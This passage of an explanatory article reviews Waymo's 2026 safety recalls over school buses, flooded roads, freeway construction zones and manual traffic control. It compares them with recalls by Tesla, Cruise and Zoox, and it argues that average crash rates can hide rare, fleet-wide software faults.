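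Some of the later incidents may have other causes. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a car in Austin, Texas, that stopped behind a school bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then drove past while the stop arms were still out. If the operator gave it wrong information, a new priority in the car's software wouldn't have helped. The article also reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations during the 2025 school year.

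The NTSB is separately investigating the Austin incidents, including one on 14 January 2026 that involved a bus on a special-needs route, and has not yet determined the cause. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March 2026. Citations are an imperfect measure of how often the cars pass buses, because someone has to report or record each violation, but a long run without any would suggest that later changes helped.

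### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 64 km/h. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The defect, as Waymo defines it, is that on faster roads its cars may slow for such water but not stop.

This is the clearest case of the software recognising a hazard but responding wrongly. Waymo doesn't explain the response, but stopping on a fast road can cause a rear-end crash and most wet patches are harmless, so slowing down may have seemed like a sensible compromise.

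Slowing down is a poor compromise if the water is deep. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for stopping, because of the traffic behind, 0.1 for driving slowly through shallow water, and 100 for driving slowly into deep water. Slowing is then better than stopping only if the chance of deep water is below about 0.9 per cent. If the software has labelled the water as potentially impassable, its estimate of that chance should probably be higher. Either the software's penalty for driving into deep water was far too low, or it used a fixed response to water that didn't weigh the two outcomes.

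As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It did not change how the cars respond to flooding. The restrictions work like a constraint that keeps the car out of situations its planner handles badly, provided that the forecast and the map are right. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing one.

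### Construction zones and other freeway hazards

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the vehicles "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

The chronology partly separates the two causes. In Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, and Waymo writes that the cars did not recognise the signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones closing off a neighbouring lane. For these seven, Waymo again lists both causes, joined by "and/or". Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* counts 13 entries in all and reports no collisions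 or injuries.

Waymo doesn't name the other freeway hazards, which might include a slow truck, a stopped car or a vehicle drifting across the lane line. A closed lane can look like a good escape route because it is often empty. It would score well on the usual tests for overlap and time to collision until the car reached the workers or equipment further along. Cones mark the lane as closed before that point, but the planner needs a separate cost for entering a lane marked that way.

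Waymo could tell the two causes apart by replaying the Bay Area events with the construction zone correctly labelled. The remedy suggests that Waymo found or suspected both faults. In its first report, dated 17 June, Waymo promised only better performance around construction zones. In the 2 July amendment, it described software that recognises the zones better, slows the car when it may be in one, and will "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards". Waymo also gave remote staff more scope to help a car that enters a zone.

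The phrase "more appropriately" does not specify how the new ranking works. If it is a fixed order, it has the same weakness as a strict ranking of objectives. A car that always treats a closed lane as the worst option might hit a stopped truck instead of moving into an empty stretch of the closed lane beside it.

### Two more recalls in November 2026

By 29 June, every Waymo vehicle that could drive without a human had the new software. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall, 26E086, because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles and that eight incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that were coned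 off for construction. None of the 11 incidents led to a collision or injury.

California banned Waymo from the state's freeways that month, calling its cars' repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide, and it was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall.

Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the phrase to California's motor vehicle department, but his link leads to the federal recall report. Unlike the June wording, the phrase doesn't mention priorities. Perhaps the summer update fixed the ranking but not the recognition problem, or perhaps Waymo described the fault more briefly this time. Either way, changing the priorities wasn't enough to keep the cars out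 of closed lanes.

The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer. The car may have stopped applying the instruction once it could no longer see the person who gave it. If so, the fault resembles the Uber test car's loss of a pedestrian's past positions more than a badly chosen weight. Waymo completed that update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

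### Recalls by Tesla, Cruise and Zoox

Tesla's "rolling stop" feature is the plainest example of a programmed priority. It let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 9 km/h if the driver-assistance software detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and several other conditions held. Tesla's engineers had written this exception deliberately, so the behavior was not a recognition failure. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars to remove the feature. The company knew of no crashes the feature had caused.

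Cruise's recall of 80 robotaxis later that year is worded similarly but points to a different fault. One of its cars stopped partway through a left turn in San Francisco, and an oncoming car hit it. Cruise said the software had faced two risks and chosen the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. The software had expected the oncoming car to turn, but that car went straight. Its ranking of the risks may have been reasonable given that wrong prediction. Cruise's 2023 recall, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, again involved a misclassification and a rule that acted on it too quickly.

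A prediction error also led Zoox to recall 270 robotaxis in May 2025, after one of them misjudged another car's movement and crashed in Las Vegas. Waymo's first recall, in February 2024, followed two collisions with the same pickup truck, which was being towed at an odd angle and didn't move as the software expected. These recalls show that not every robotaxi crash comes from a bad cost function.

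### Low crash rates and rare faults

Waymo defends its cars by saying they crash much less often than human drivers. In September 2026 it put the reduction in serious crashes at 95 per cent. Rivers repeats this figure without describing how Waymo calculated it.

In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers compared the crash rate over 91 million kilometres of driverless travel with that of human drivers in the same cities. They took the human figures mostly from police reports and adjusted them for unreported injuries and for the areas where Waymo's cars drove. Waymo had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian.

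Those are large differences, and the recalls don't refute them. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't affect the crash rate. The 2025 comparison also ends in January 2025, before the school-bus fault, and covers ordinary streets but not the freeways where the cars later entered construction zones.

Even a crash rate that included every road could hide a rare but dangerous fault. Suppose a fleet has 2 serious crashes in a year, and human drivers would have 40 over the same distance, so the fleet's reduction is 95 per cent. Now suppose its cars pass 100 stopped school buses a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each time of hitting a child. That adds an average of 0.1 crashes a year and lowers the reduction to 94.75 per cent. The change would be too small to detect in a year's crash data, but anyone watching a car pass a stopped school bus would see the problem.

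The lack of collisions in construction zones is also weak evidence of safety. The 2026 recalls describe 24 entries into construction zones or closed lanes, none of which led to a collision. If the entries were independent, that record would be compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12 per cent per entry. Seven happened on one day in one region, so the entries weren't independent and the evidence is even weaker.

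This clustering sets robotaxis apart from human drivers. When a person misreads a row of cones, usually only that driver makes the mistake, but the cars in a fleet run much the same software and may all make the same mistake at the same place. An average crash rate doesn't capture that risk. Shared software also means that one good update can correct thousands of cars within days, though the school-bus and freeway recalls show that the first update may not be enough.
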